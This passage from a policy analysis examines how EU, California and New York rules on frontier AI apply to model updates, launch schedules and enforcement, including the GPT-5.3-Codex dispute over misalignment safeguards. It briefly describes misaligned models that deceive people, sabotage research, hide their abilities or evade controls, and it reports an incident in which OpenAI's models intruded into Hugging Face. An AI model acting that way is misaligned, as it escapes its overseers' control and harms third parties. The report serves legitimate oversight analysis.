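The cyber result applies fairly directly to California's law. Anthropic's Tier 2 is for models that can carry out a whole operation alone, which is close to the law's category of cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. A Tier 1 result therefore means that Anthropic judged the model to fall short of that. Given the warning that the model was getting closer to Tier 2, a summary that gave only the tier would be accurate but more reassuring than the evidence justified.

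The evidence on AI research capability is the weakest, because Anthropic skipped its automated tests for this model. California doesn't require any particular test, so skipping them isn't a violation in itself. But readers have less evidence about a capability that could matter a great deal for keeping control of later models.

The card also includes information that California doesn't require. One example is the inconclusive result on harmful manipulation, which isn't a catastrophic risk under the state's definition. The law requires information only about outside evaluators who took part, so Anthropic would not have had to mention that it declined to give the UK AI Security Institute access before release.

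The fourth summary is the hardest to assess because an outsider would have to check the card for evidence that Anthropic kept each promise in its Frontier Compliance Framework. For example, Anthropic doesn't say how long its own evaluations took, but that would be a gap in the summary only if Anthropic had promised a minimum testing time in the framework.

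## Deciding whether an updated model needs new documents

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, followed by the GPT-5.6 models and then GPT-6 Astra in September. Developers also change released models by training them further, giving them new tools or adjusting their safeguards. Preparing a full set of launch documents for every change would be impractical, but the original documents can go out of date within months.

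In the EU, a developer's update to its own model rarely counts as a new model, but it can still require a new risk assessment and an updated Model Report. In California and New York, a developer must publish a transparency report for each new or "substantially modified" model. Large developers mostly decide for themselves what counts as a substantial modification.

### When further training stays within the same model

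Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that gives it general abilities. It remains the same model whatever changes its developer makes later, before or after launch. According to the law firm Orrick, an earlier draft allowed for the possibility that a developer's own changes could create a new model, but the final version doesn't.

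A developer that spends six months on reinforcement learning can therefore update its technical file without starting a new one. The rule might also widen the EU's extension for older models, which runs to August 2027. On a literal reading, a much better version released in 2026 would share that deadline if it came from the same pre-training run as an older model. GPT-5, which was released just after the cut-off, would qualify only if it came from the same run as a product already on sale. The Commission might well disagree with this reading. Its guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

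The Commission mentions that distillation (training a model on a larger model's outputs) and quantisation (storing a model's weights less precisely, often to make it cheaper to run) blur the line between models. A quantised copy is most naturally treated as the same model. A small model with its own large pre-training run looks new, even if it was also distilled from a larger one.

### When another company changes the model

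A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with 6×10^25 operations, the threshold is 2×10^25 operations.

If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model this is about 3.3×10^24 operations, a sixth of the figure in the example. Developers rarely publish training totals, so the lower figure could matter in practice.

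A company that passes the test with an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its changes and the new training data, according to the European Commission. If the model is a systemic-risk model, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen the effect of such a large change.

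Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), some institutions have materially changed a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking at changes in behaviour instead. This could catch important modifications that use little compute, though someone would have to test for them.

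It can also be unclear who made the change. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, the developer usually keeps control of the weights. The Commission believes this control may be important, so the change might count as the developer's.

### What makes a Model Report out of date

Measure 7.6 of the Code requires a signatory to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the risks being acceptable has been "materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give these examples of grounds:

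- One of the conditions that the developer listed at launch as undermining its case has come true.
- The model's abilities or behaviour have changed materially, or will, for example through further training, new tools or more computing at run time.
- People are using the model in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Better tests have appeared, or the old ones have turned out to be misleading.

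How much a developer can change a model without updating the documents therefore depends on the case it made at launch. If it argued that the model was too weak to help with a cyberattack, a modest improvement could undermine the argument. A developer that showed its safeguards would hold even for a much stronger model can improve the model further before the documents need updating.

| Reason for the update | When the developer must finish it |
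|---|---|
| The developer deliberately changes the model and releases the change | Before the change reaches the market |
| Something else undermines the case, such as an incident | Within a reasonable time after the developer learns of it |
| Six months have passed, and the model is among the developer's most capable on the market | By the end of the six months, unless an exception applies |

Each of these updates requires a full risk assessment, but the developer can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. The assessment and report can delay only deliberate changes, because only those must stay off the market until both are finished.

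The AI Office may not see an updated Model Report until after the changed model is released. A first report must reach the Office by launch, but an updated report is due within five business days of the company confirming the update. A company that confirms its update and releases the changed model on Monday 7 June 2027 can file the updated report on Monday 14 June. It can also use the 15-business-day extension, on the same terms as for a first report.

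The six-monthly rule has three exceptions. A developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model passes the "similarly safe or safer" test for every systemic risk.

If a company filed its last report on 1 March 2027 and plans to release a better model on 20 September, it can skip the update due on 1 September. If the release then slips to December, the company probably can't keep relying on the exception and will have to start the update late. No launch has to wait for a six-monthly update, but testing for the update could take evaluators away from the next model.

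### The "similarly safe or safer" test

Appendix 2 of the Code reduces the duties for a model that is no riskier than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk.

A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, been found to have acceptable risks, and had its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison. Under the Code, developers are presumed to know enough about their own models. Finally, there must be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

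The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer can't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, which are quick tests that still have to be state of the art. The developer can disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference, for example in tools or safeguards, could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

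The developer must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

If the model passes the test, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators or a public summary of the Model Report. If it passes for every risk, the developer can also stop the six-monthly updates. The developer still has to assess the risks and file a Model Report.

A reference model can lose its status, for instance if an incident shows that its risks were greater than the developer thought. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. If the reference model lost its status on 1 April 2027, the newer model could stay on sale without outside testing until 1 October. But the incident might also undermine the newer model's Model Report, which the developer would then have to update within a reasonable time.

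### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

California requires a large developer to describe in its safety framework how it determines when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. The state doesn't set a percentage or a test for substantial modification. The framework New York requires covers the same topic in more detail. As with testing, the developer must follow what it wrote, however loose that is. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they can rely only on the ordinary meaning of substantial modification.

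OpenAI and Anthropic both sort models into risk tiers, which would be a convenient basis for deciding when an updated model needs new documents. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), covered models go through automated tests before deployment, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a new tier. The company treats its test results as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may bring out more ability later. By that reasoning, a model can become more dangerous without further training.

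Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) also describes a tiered system. For a future federal law, the company proposed that developers update their system cards if models are "substantially modified", but the post doesn't define the phrase.

If both companies required new documents only when a model changed tier, they could still disagree about whether the same update needed them. OpenAI's Tier 1 for cyberattacks includes models that are no more helpful than public sources as well as models that give material technical help with known methods. Anthropic's Tier 1 starts at meaningful technical help. If an update took a model from being no more helpful than public sources to giving material technical help, the model would stay in OpenAI's Tier 1 but enter Anthropic's.

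Tiers this wide would make a poor test on their own. A model could improve greatly within one tier without needing a new report, while a model just below the next tier would need one after a small improvement. A test based on extra training compute would be easier to apply, but it would not cover new tools.

### An update that adds tools

Suppose a company launches a frontier model in March 2027. In June it gives the model a web browser and a command line, and lets it use ten times as much compute on each task. The weights stay the same, but the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rises from 30% to 55%.

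In the EU this is still the same model, but Measure 7.6 lists new tools and more run-time computing as possible grounds for updating the report. If the company's case in March relied on the model failing most hacking tasks, the company must complete a new assessment and an updated report before the release. The updated model can't pass the "similarly safe or safer" test for cyberattacks with the March version as the reference, because the score has risen by much more than a small amount.

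The assessment could easily delay the release. If the product work takes 10 business days and, meanwhile, testing takes 20 and the report another three, the company releases the update after 23 business days instead of 10.

The company could have taken steps in March to avoid most of this delay. The Code requires evaluators to test a model with the kinds of tools the developer is planning or considering for it. If the first assessment had covered the browser, the command line and the extra computing power, the company might have needed only a short check in June.

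New tools could also affect whether the European Commission designates a model below 10^25 operations as systemic-risk. The Commission notes that tool use and autonomy can be decisive when it considers this.

In California, whether an updated model needs a new transparency report depends on the company's own criteria. If the criteria include capabilities, the company probably has to publish a new report on release day. If they cover only further training, it doesn't, but it would still have to be careful with its public claims, since repeating March's reassuring hacking result in June could mislead people about the updated model.

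### A cheaper model with lower scores

In July the same company launches a smaller model at a tenth of the price. It trained this model in a separate pre-training run, using 4×10^25 operations in total. The model has the same tools and safeguards as the March version and scores lower on every relevant benchmark.

The separate run makes it a new model in the EU. The company must notify the Commission and prepare the technical file, training summary and Model Report, but it can keep its existing framework. The company can probably skip the outside evaluators by using the March version as the reference model. How much time this saves depends on whether outside testing would have taken longer than the company's own tests and the product work.

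A lower price could still raise the risk. Suppose the March version finds a usable security flaw in 20% of attempts and the cheaper model in only 5%, but an attacker can make ten attempts with the cheaper model for the price of one with the March version. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10), twice the chance from one attempt with the March version. The Code lists scalability as a possible source of risk, so the company should consider the effect of the lower price before it relies on the cheaper model's lower scores.

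The cheaper model does not need a transparency report in California or New York because it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If training had taken 1.2×10^26 operations, it would be a new frontier model and need a full report, even if its scores were low.

### Splitting a large release into small ones

A developer could try to avoid updating its documents by releasing a large improvement in pieces. For example, if it has a method that would raise a model's hacking score from 30% to 60%, it could release ten model updates that add three percentage points each, so that no single update looks important.

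This shouldn't work well under the Code. The developer has to ask whether its case still holds, so all the changes since the last report count together. If the case depended on a score below 45%, it would no longer hold after the fifth update. A developer that had planned all ten updates from the start would arguably need to update the report before the first one, because Measure 7.6 also covers changes that "will" happen.

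The six-monthly rule is a backstop, but a company with monthly releases might try to avoid it by repeatedly claiming the exception for a more capable model that is less than a month away. A new version of the same model doesn't clearly qualify for that exception, and a new model needs its own Model Report.

The "similarly safe or safer" test is easier to exploit. A slightly stronger version can become the next reference model once it has gone through the full assessment and the AI Office has received its report, even if no outside evaluator tested it. Five two-point increases would add ten points without outside testing if each counted as small. The Code's safety margin and its instruction to interpret the rules according to their purpose both count against this practice, but the AI Office would have to notice the pattern.

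In California and New York, the need for a new report depends largely on whether a developer's criteria compare each version with the last one it released or the last one it reported on. If they use the last release, ten small updates might never require a report. Splitting a release into small updates would save the developer little time, since the report takes only a few days to write. The developer would have more reason to do it if it wanted to avoid publishing an awkward test result.

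## Fitting the duties into a launch calendar

Suppose a large frontier developer that has signed the Code of Practice wants to launch a model in the EU, California and New York on the same day. It trained the model with 2×10^26 operations, notified the Commission months ago and has already hired outside evaluators. It picks its release candidate on Monday 11 January 2027. The schedule is illustrative, but the legal deadlines in it are real.

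### The schedule

| Date in 2027 | Step | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 January | New York disclosure statement on file | New York law takes effect |
| 11 January | Release candidate chosen; testing starts | Developer's decision |
| 1 February | Cautious date for confirming any framework update | Two weeks before launch |
| 5 February | Testing ends | 20 business days, the Code's example of adequate time |
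| 8 February | AI Office has access to an update confirmed on 1 February | Five business days after confirmation |
| 8–12 February | Decision on the risks; last writing | Developer's estimate |
| 15 February | Launch; Model Report filed; training summary and state transparency reports published | Due by launch |
| 8 March | Full Model Report, if the developer filed an interim one | 15 business days after launch |
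| 15 August | Updated Model Report, unless an exception applies | Six months after the first |

Most of these duties run alongside the tests or fall on launch day. Only the 20 days of testing and the five days of deciding and writing must happen in sequence, so the critical path is 25 business days.

The developer's first framework was due four weeks after it notified the Commission, so it should have been in place for months. The 1 February date matters only if the developer wants to change the framework before this launch. Samwald and colleagues set no pre-launch deadline for updates, so the developer could probably confirm the change later, but 1 February is the safe choice. If it makes a material change that day, it has until 3 March to publish the new text under both California law and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*.

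Two small filing jobs could cause trouble in launch week. According to the European Commission, developers must send their documents to the AI Office through EU SEND, a secure online platform, so the company should check well before 15 February that its access works. The New York disclosure statement can also go out of date. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would probably require the company to file again before launch if a funding round that closed on 10 February gave a new investor a 5% stake.

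The Code doesn't define "business day". A company that doesn't count the US federal holidays on 18 January and 15 February as business days would launch on 17 February instead.

### How much delay the law adds

The delay that a law adds is the length of the path it requires minus the length of the path the developer would have taken anyway, or zero if the result is negative:

added delay = max(0, required path − developer's own path)

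The required path here takes 25 business days. This causes no delay for a developer that would have taken 40 business days anyway, perhaps to prepare its servers and apps. If a developer would otherwise have taken 10 business days, its launch is delayed by 15, from 25 January to 15 February.

The formula only works if the required path includes any product work that can't run alongside the tests. If the developer needs three days to roll the model out after its decision, the required path grows to 28 days. The slower developer still loses nothing, but the faster one now loses 18 days.

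It also helps to apply the rule to each law separately. Suppose the faster developer has planned eight days of tests and two days to decide, and can write the four state summaries during those two days. California and New York then add no delay, unless the company's own framework promises longer testing. All 15 days come from the Code. If several laws required extra time, the developer would wait for the longest path, not the sum of all the paths.

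### Replacing the release candidate

After 15 days of testing, on Friday 29 January, the developer might find that a newer version of the model is better and decide to launch it instead.

| | Testing before the switch | Testing after it | Decision and writing | Total business days | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switch | 20 | – | 5 | 25 | 15 February |
| Half of the tests reused | 15 | 10 | 5 | 30 | 22 February |
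| All tests repeated | 15 | 20 | 5 | 40 | 8 March |

The switch sets the developer back by the number of days of work it has to discard. If the developer repeats everything, it loses all 15 days. If half of the 20-day programme still counts, ten of those 15 days were useful and it loses only five.

The middle row is optimistic if the tests run in parallel, because reusing results then brings the launch forward only if it shortens the slowest set of tests. For example, if the biology and cyber tests each take the full 20 days, reusing all the biology results saves a lot of work, but the new version still needs 20 days of cyber tests and the launch is still on 8 March.

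A developer that had planned 40 business days anyway could repeat everything and still launch on time, with no slack left. The developer that had planned 10 could have launched the first candidate on 15 February, so the last three weeks of its wait until 8 March come from choosing a better model, not from the law.

It could also do both, launching the first candidate on 15 February and releasing the better version as an update. The update would need its own full assessment before release. If the same evaluators began that assessment on 8 February, the update would be ready on 15 March. Customers would get a new model three weeks sooner than if the company had switched, but they would get the better one a week later.

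### Ways to launch sooner

The developer can shorten the wait in several ways, at least for some of its customers. The dates below apply if nothing else in the schedule changes.

| Choice | Launch | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Do 12 of the 20 testing days on earlier versions | 28 January | The results may not hold for the final version |
| Draft during training, so that deciding and writing take three days | 11 February | Rewriting if the results are a surprise |
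| File an interim report, saving the same two days | 11 February; full report by 4 March | Depends on the AI Office's view of the developer |
| Launch in the United States after 10 business days | 25 January there; 15 February in the EU | May break the developer's own framework |
| Start with selected customers | 15 February for them; later for everyone else | The documents are due just as early |

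**Testing earlier versions** saves the most time for a worldwide launch, because testing takes up most of the 25 days. If the team does 12 days of testing in December, it needs only eight more after 11 January. The required path falls to 13 business days, and the developer that would have taken 10 days is delayed by three days instead of 15.

Developers that follow the Code have to test during training anyway. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests testing at every doubling of effective compute (roughly, training compute adjusted for better methods), after each stage of post-training, and before giving the model new tools. A run that grew from 5×10^25 to 2×10^26 operations with the same methods would double its effective compute twice, so it would be tested twice on that basis.

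However, these are lighter tests, and the Code doesn't hold them to the standards of the full assessment. A developer that wants its December results to count towards the 20 days should use qualified staff for those tests and make a serious attempt to draw out the model's abilities. It can then run a short set of automated tests on the release candidate and repeat the full tests only for risks where the scores have changed.

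**Drafting during training** can save only part of the five days after testing, because someone still has to read the last results and make a decision. But it takes little effort and combines well with early testing. With eight days of tests and three days of deciding and writing, the process takes 11 days and the launch falls on 26 January. The developer that would otherwise have taken 10 days loses only one day.

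**The interim report** shortens the same five days, so a developer that has already drafted well gains little from it. It may be more useful as insurance against delay. If the developer finds errors in the tables of results on 11 February, it can still launch on 15 February, as long as the errors don't affect its reasons for proceeding.

The extension depends on the developer's good faith, and the AI Office now has more information to judge it. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Such questions don't imply bad faith, but a company that had answered them late or poorly would be unwise to rely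 on the extension when setting its launch date.

### Launching in the United States first

A developer could release the model in the United States on 25 January, publish its California and New York reports that day, and delay the European release until 15 February. Most of its customers might then face no delay.

To do this, the developer has to keep the model off the EU market until then. The law firm Freshfields lists the European Commission's examples of ways a model can enter that market, which include an API, a cloud service, a chatbot, an app store and a copy on a customer's own servers. The developer would have to close all of these to European customers, including any run by its cloud partners. It would also have to keep the model out of the services it already sells in Europe, since the Commission says that even internal use behind those services could count as placing the model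 on the market.

Regional launches are possible. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in June 2026 with a preview for a small group of partners in the United States only, as Ammon News' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported. OpenAI attributed the limits to a request from the US government rather than to European paperwork. Restricting access by nationality seems much harder than restricting it by country. Two weeks earlier, the White House had ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its models, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals.

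A European delay can have causes other than the AI Act. Constantin's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026) reports that Google blocked Gemini Spark, which runs errands on the web, in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK without giving a reason. Switzerland and the UK are outside the EU, so the Act alone is an unlikely explanation. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) points to data protection laws as another cause of delays.

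The developer's own framework may be the bigger obstacle. Anthropic, for example, uses one document for Europe and the American states. If such a document commits the developer to a full assessment before any release, launching in the United States after a shorter assessment would violate state law. The developer could write a separate, weaker rule for American releases, but would have to publish it.

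The Code might also delay a US-only launch, because a signatory must judge the risks acceptable before any "use" of the model, and the Code's definition of "use" includes use by others. It's debatable whether this requirement applies when all the customers are in the United States. A careful signatory would at least want to decide whether the risks are acceptable before launching anywhere, even if the European documents came later.

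### Starting with selected customers

A limited release to customers who use the model for their own work doesn't postpone when the documents are due. The 15-business-day period for a full Model Report also starts when the first customer in the EU gets access.

A staged release can still get the model to some customers sooner, because the Code lists staged access among its examples of safeguards. A developer may be able to show that the risks are acceptable with 50 vetted customers before it can show this for the general public.

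Suppose the tests end on 5 February and show that people can get past the biology filter. If building and testing a better one takes 15 business days, as in the earlier example, and the company needs another five to decide and write, the general release moves to 8 March. If the company can justify a limited release with the old filter, vetted customers could have the model on 15 February, three weeks earlier.

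The developer could also learn from monitoring use during those three weeks, and the Code suggests widening access on the basis of such monitoring. But 50 vetted customers are a poor sample of the people likely to attack a filter, so three weeks without incident would be weak evidence that the public release was safe. The developer would probably need to update its Model Report before 8 March, since the filter and the range of users would change.

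### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that the developer treats 20 business days as a minimum and spends all of them on the final candidate, though the Code specifies neither. If ten days were enough because the tests were familiar and the model was similar to the last one, the required path would take 15 business days and the faster developer would lose five days instead of 15. A company that has not signed the Code has no 20-day figure to follow, although the AI Act still requires it to evaluate the model.

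Other assumptions could make the wait longer. The schedule assumes that different teams test different risks at the same time. If one team had to test two risks in turn, at 20 days each, the path would grow to 45 business days and the launch would move to 15 March. Signatories to the Code commit to providing enough staff, and enough computing power to run tests in parallel and repeat them, which should make this delay less likely. The launch would also move to 15 March if the developer waited until 11 January to begin a 20-day public search for outside evaluators.

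The schedule also assumes that the model passes. In the case of the weak biology filter, a general release takes 40 business days instead of 25, and doing paperwork earlier would not have saved any of the extra 15 days. The law is responsible for this three-week delay only if the developer would otherwise have released the model with the old filter, in which case the public also gets a safer model because of the law.

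## Checking whether a launch met its duties

After a launch, outsiders can check the developer's public documents for late dates, missing items and broken promises. They can't see the Model Report or the test records behind the documents, so checking them depends on officials and, eventually, independent auditors.

### What outsiders can check

| Question | Public evidence | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
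| Were the documents on time? | Dates on the public documents; saved copies of web pages | When the AI Office received the Model Report |
| Is anything missing? | California's list of eleven items; the EU form for the training summary | Contents of the Model Report and technical file |
| Did the developer follow its framework? | The framework and the system card, read side by side | Test records, internal decisions and often the length of testing |
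| Are its safety claims true? | Reports from outside evaluators | Results for each version of the model |
| Do the state laws cover the model? | Usually nothing | Number of training operations |

Lateness is the easiest failure to prove, because anyone can compare two dates. GPT-5.5's training summary, for example, came out three months after the model. But a company can edit a web page after launch, so a copy saved on launch day is better evidence than the date on the page.

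Comparing a launch with the developer's framework is much slower. An outsider has to find every promise that applies before a release, work out its conditions, and look in the system card for evidence that the company kept it. The card often has none either way, but that doesn't prove a breach, because the state laws require only summaries.

An accusation under state law can also fail because the model's training compute, which the accuser never saw, turns out to be below the legal threshold.

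### What officials can see

The AI Office receives a Model Report for every systemic-risk model. California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but only the Attorney General can seek penalties.

California's Attorney General can demand a company's records during an investigation. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) reports that Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September. The subpoena was part of an inquiry into incidents that included an intrusion by OpenAI's models into Hugging Face, another AI company. Officials can use a subpoena to obtain test records that outsiders don't have, but they first need a reason to investigate.

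*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, objects mainly that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

Whistleblowers may be the weakest of these sources. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed whom it protects, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). An employee who sues under the law can win only a court order and legal fees, as Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains. Someone who reported that a company had cut its tests short would therefore risk their career for very little compensation.

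### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) for its new coding model. The launch was the first OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. A model at that level removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI wasn't certain the model was this capable, but couldn't rule it out. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, and it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios on simulated networks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex.

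Within days, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore California law. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The dispute is about safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that deceives people, sabotages research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did have safeguards against malicious users, including training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations and checking some users' identities.

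The disputed rule is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Four passages bear on it.

| Passage | Content | Whose reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cyber capability | Misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy | Midas Project's |
| Risks of High cyber capability | A model could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | OpenAI's |
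| Response to long-range autonomy | A misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Either, depending on whether it covers every such model or only autonomous ones |
| Arguments such a report might make | "Lack of Autonomous Capability" | Midas Project's |

In the system card, OpenAI stated that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, and it promised to clarify it in future versions. It had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it.

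An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy. The company based this on indirect tests and on the judgment of its experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that he didn't find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted that the company could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

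### Which reading is better

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The sentence that imposes the safeguards has no autonomy condition. The last row of the table is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's position. If a company can cite a model's lack of autonomy as an argument in a safeguards report, it would normally still write the report. OpenAI treated the lack of autonomy as a reason not to need the safeguards.

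OpenAI's reading has some basis in the framework, which links the danger from a misaligned hacking model to autonomy. Some evidence also suggests that the rule was unclear before OpenAI had to defend a launch. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, concluded that High cyber capability "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

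Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed good grounds to believe that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The system card gave mixed evidence. The model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside test of multi-stage cyber operations. But testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make new findings after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI itself took the simulated attacks as a sign of improved long-horizon autonomy. The company also admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had not set a threshold for it.

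OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but it went ahead without the misalignment safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. Applying the same cautious rule to autonomy would have made the safeguards necessary on either reading of the requirement.

### Whether following the rule would have delayed the launch

The disputed safeguards apply to large-scale internal deployment. So on the narrowest version of the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could perhaps have released the model on the same day if it had restricted its own staff's use. It's less clear whether OpenAI also had to meet the separate duty to write a misalignment safeguards report before releasing the model outside the company.

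OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. Building real-time monitoring would have been a substantial engineering project and could have taken a while.

The company had two faster options. It could have argued in a report that the model lacked the autonomy to cause severe harm, as it was already doing in the system card. That might have taken a few days, plus time for the Safety Advisory Group to review the report. Or it could have amended the framework. California's 30-day rule would have given it until 6 March to publish a change made on 4 February.

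An amendment would not have excused any earlier breach, because OpenAI's staff were already using the model before the launch, but it would have settled most of the dispute over the launch itself. The note in the system card partly serves the same purpose, since OpenAI published it on launch day with an explanation. However, the company presented the note as a clarification of the existing rule and left the rewording for later.

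The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. It doesn't seem to have announced a finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex since then. In its November lawsuit over cybersecurity incidents, the state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a much older legal claim than SB 53, so other developers would not learn how to read their frameworks from a state victory on that ground.

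### Enforcing rules that companies write for themselves

The state writes ordinary regulations and can explain what they mean. Under SB 53, officials have to enforce a safety framework that the company wrote, and the company can say that it meant something else. Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the side that drafted it. Reading safety frameworks the same way would be sensible, because otherwise a developer could gain by writing unclearly.

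The larger problem is that developers have an incentive to promise little. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because the company's framework tied a named safeguard to a named risk level. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the alleged breach was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

OpenAI's framework leaves the company a lot of room. Its leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The company can also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. If it does, it must announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that the overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) that the document guarantees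 no risk-reducing practices. This seems too strong as a description of how OpenAI behaves, since the company did add safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it may be close to right about what an official could force the company to do.

The Midas Project made a second allegation in September. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to assessing each new model on four kinds of risk and assigning it risk tiers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers. This allegation is simpler to check because anyone can search the cards for the tiers.

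OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It told Fortune that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its work on severe risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity.

That answer works reasonably well for cyberattacks, where a reader can roughly translate one rating into the other, but badly for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess as a separate category. OpenAI may have assigned the missing tiers privately. But if the models are above California's threshold and the newer document is the company's framework under state law, its transparency reports should have summarised the results. Adding a few tiers to a finished card would take very little time once the assessments existed, so any time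 saved would have come from skipping the assessments.

### The AI Office's powers and first requests

The AI Office depends less on a company's own promises, because the AI Act and the Code set external standards. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The Act sets out a rough order for using these powers. Under Article 91, officials can ask for documents and other information. Under Article 92, they can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is insufficient or if they are investigating systemic risks. Under Article 93, they can tell a company to comply with its duties or, if an evaluation raises serious concerns, to reduce the risk. They can also require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. They may first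 hold a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer commitments.

None of these steps has to happen before a launch. But a company that expects hard questions might spend a few extra days on its Model Report, because a recall would be far worse for it than the delay.

The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports that they went to providers of general-purpose AI models under the title "Simple request for information", but were more complicated than the title suggests. Providers of systemic-risk models also got questions about their duties under Article 55, which covers model evaluation, risk reduction, serious incidents and cybersecurity.

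The requests suggest that the AI Office expects developers to have worked out whether they are covered, drafted their documentation, appointed an EU representative if they need one, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office has since opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

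The AI Office doesn't seem to have published the recipients' names, the full list of questions or the answers. No fine or order to change a model seems to have followed by early December. The Commission's November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned safety incidents, and it isn't clear whether they were connected to the August requests. Outsiders can therefore tell that enforcement has begun, but not whether any particular launch met its duties.

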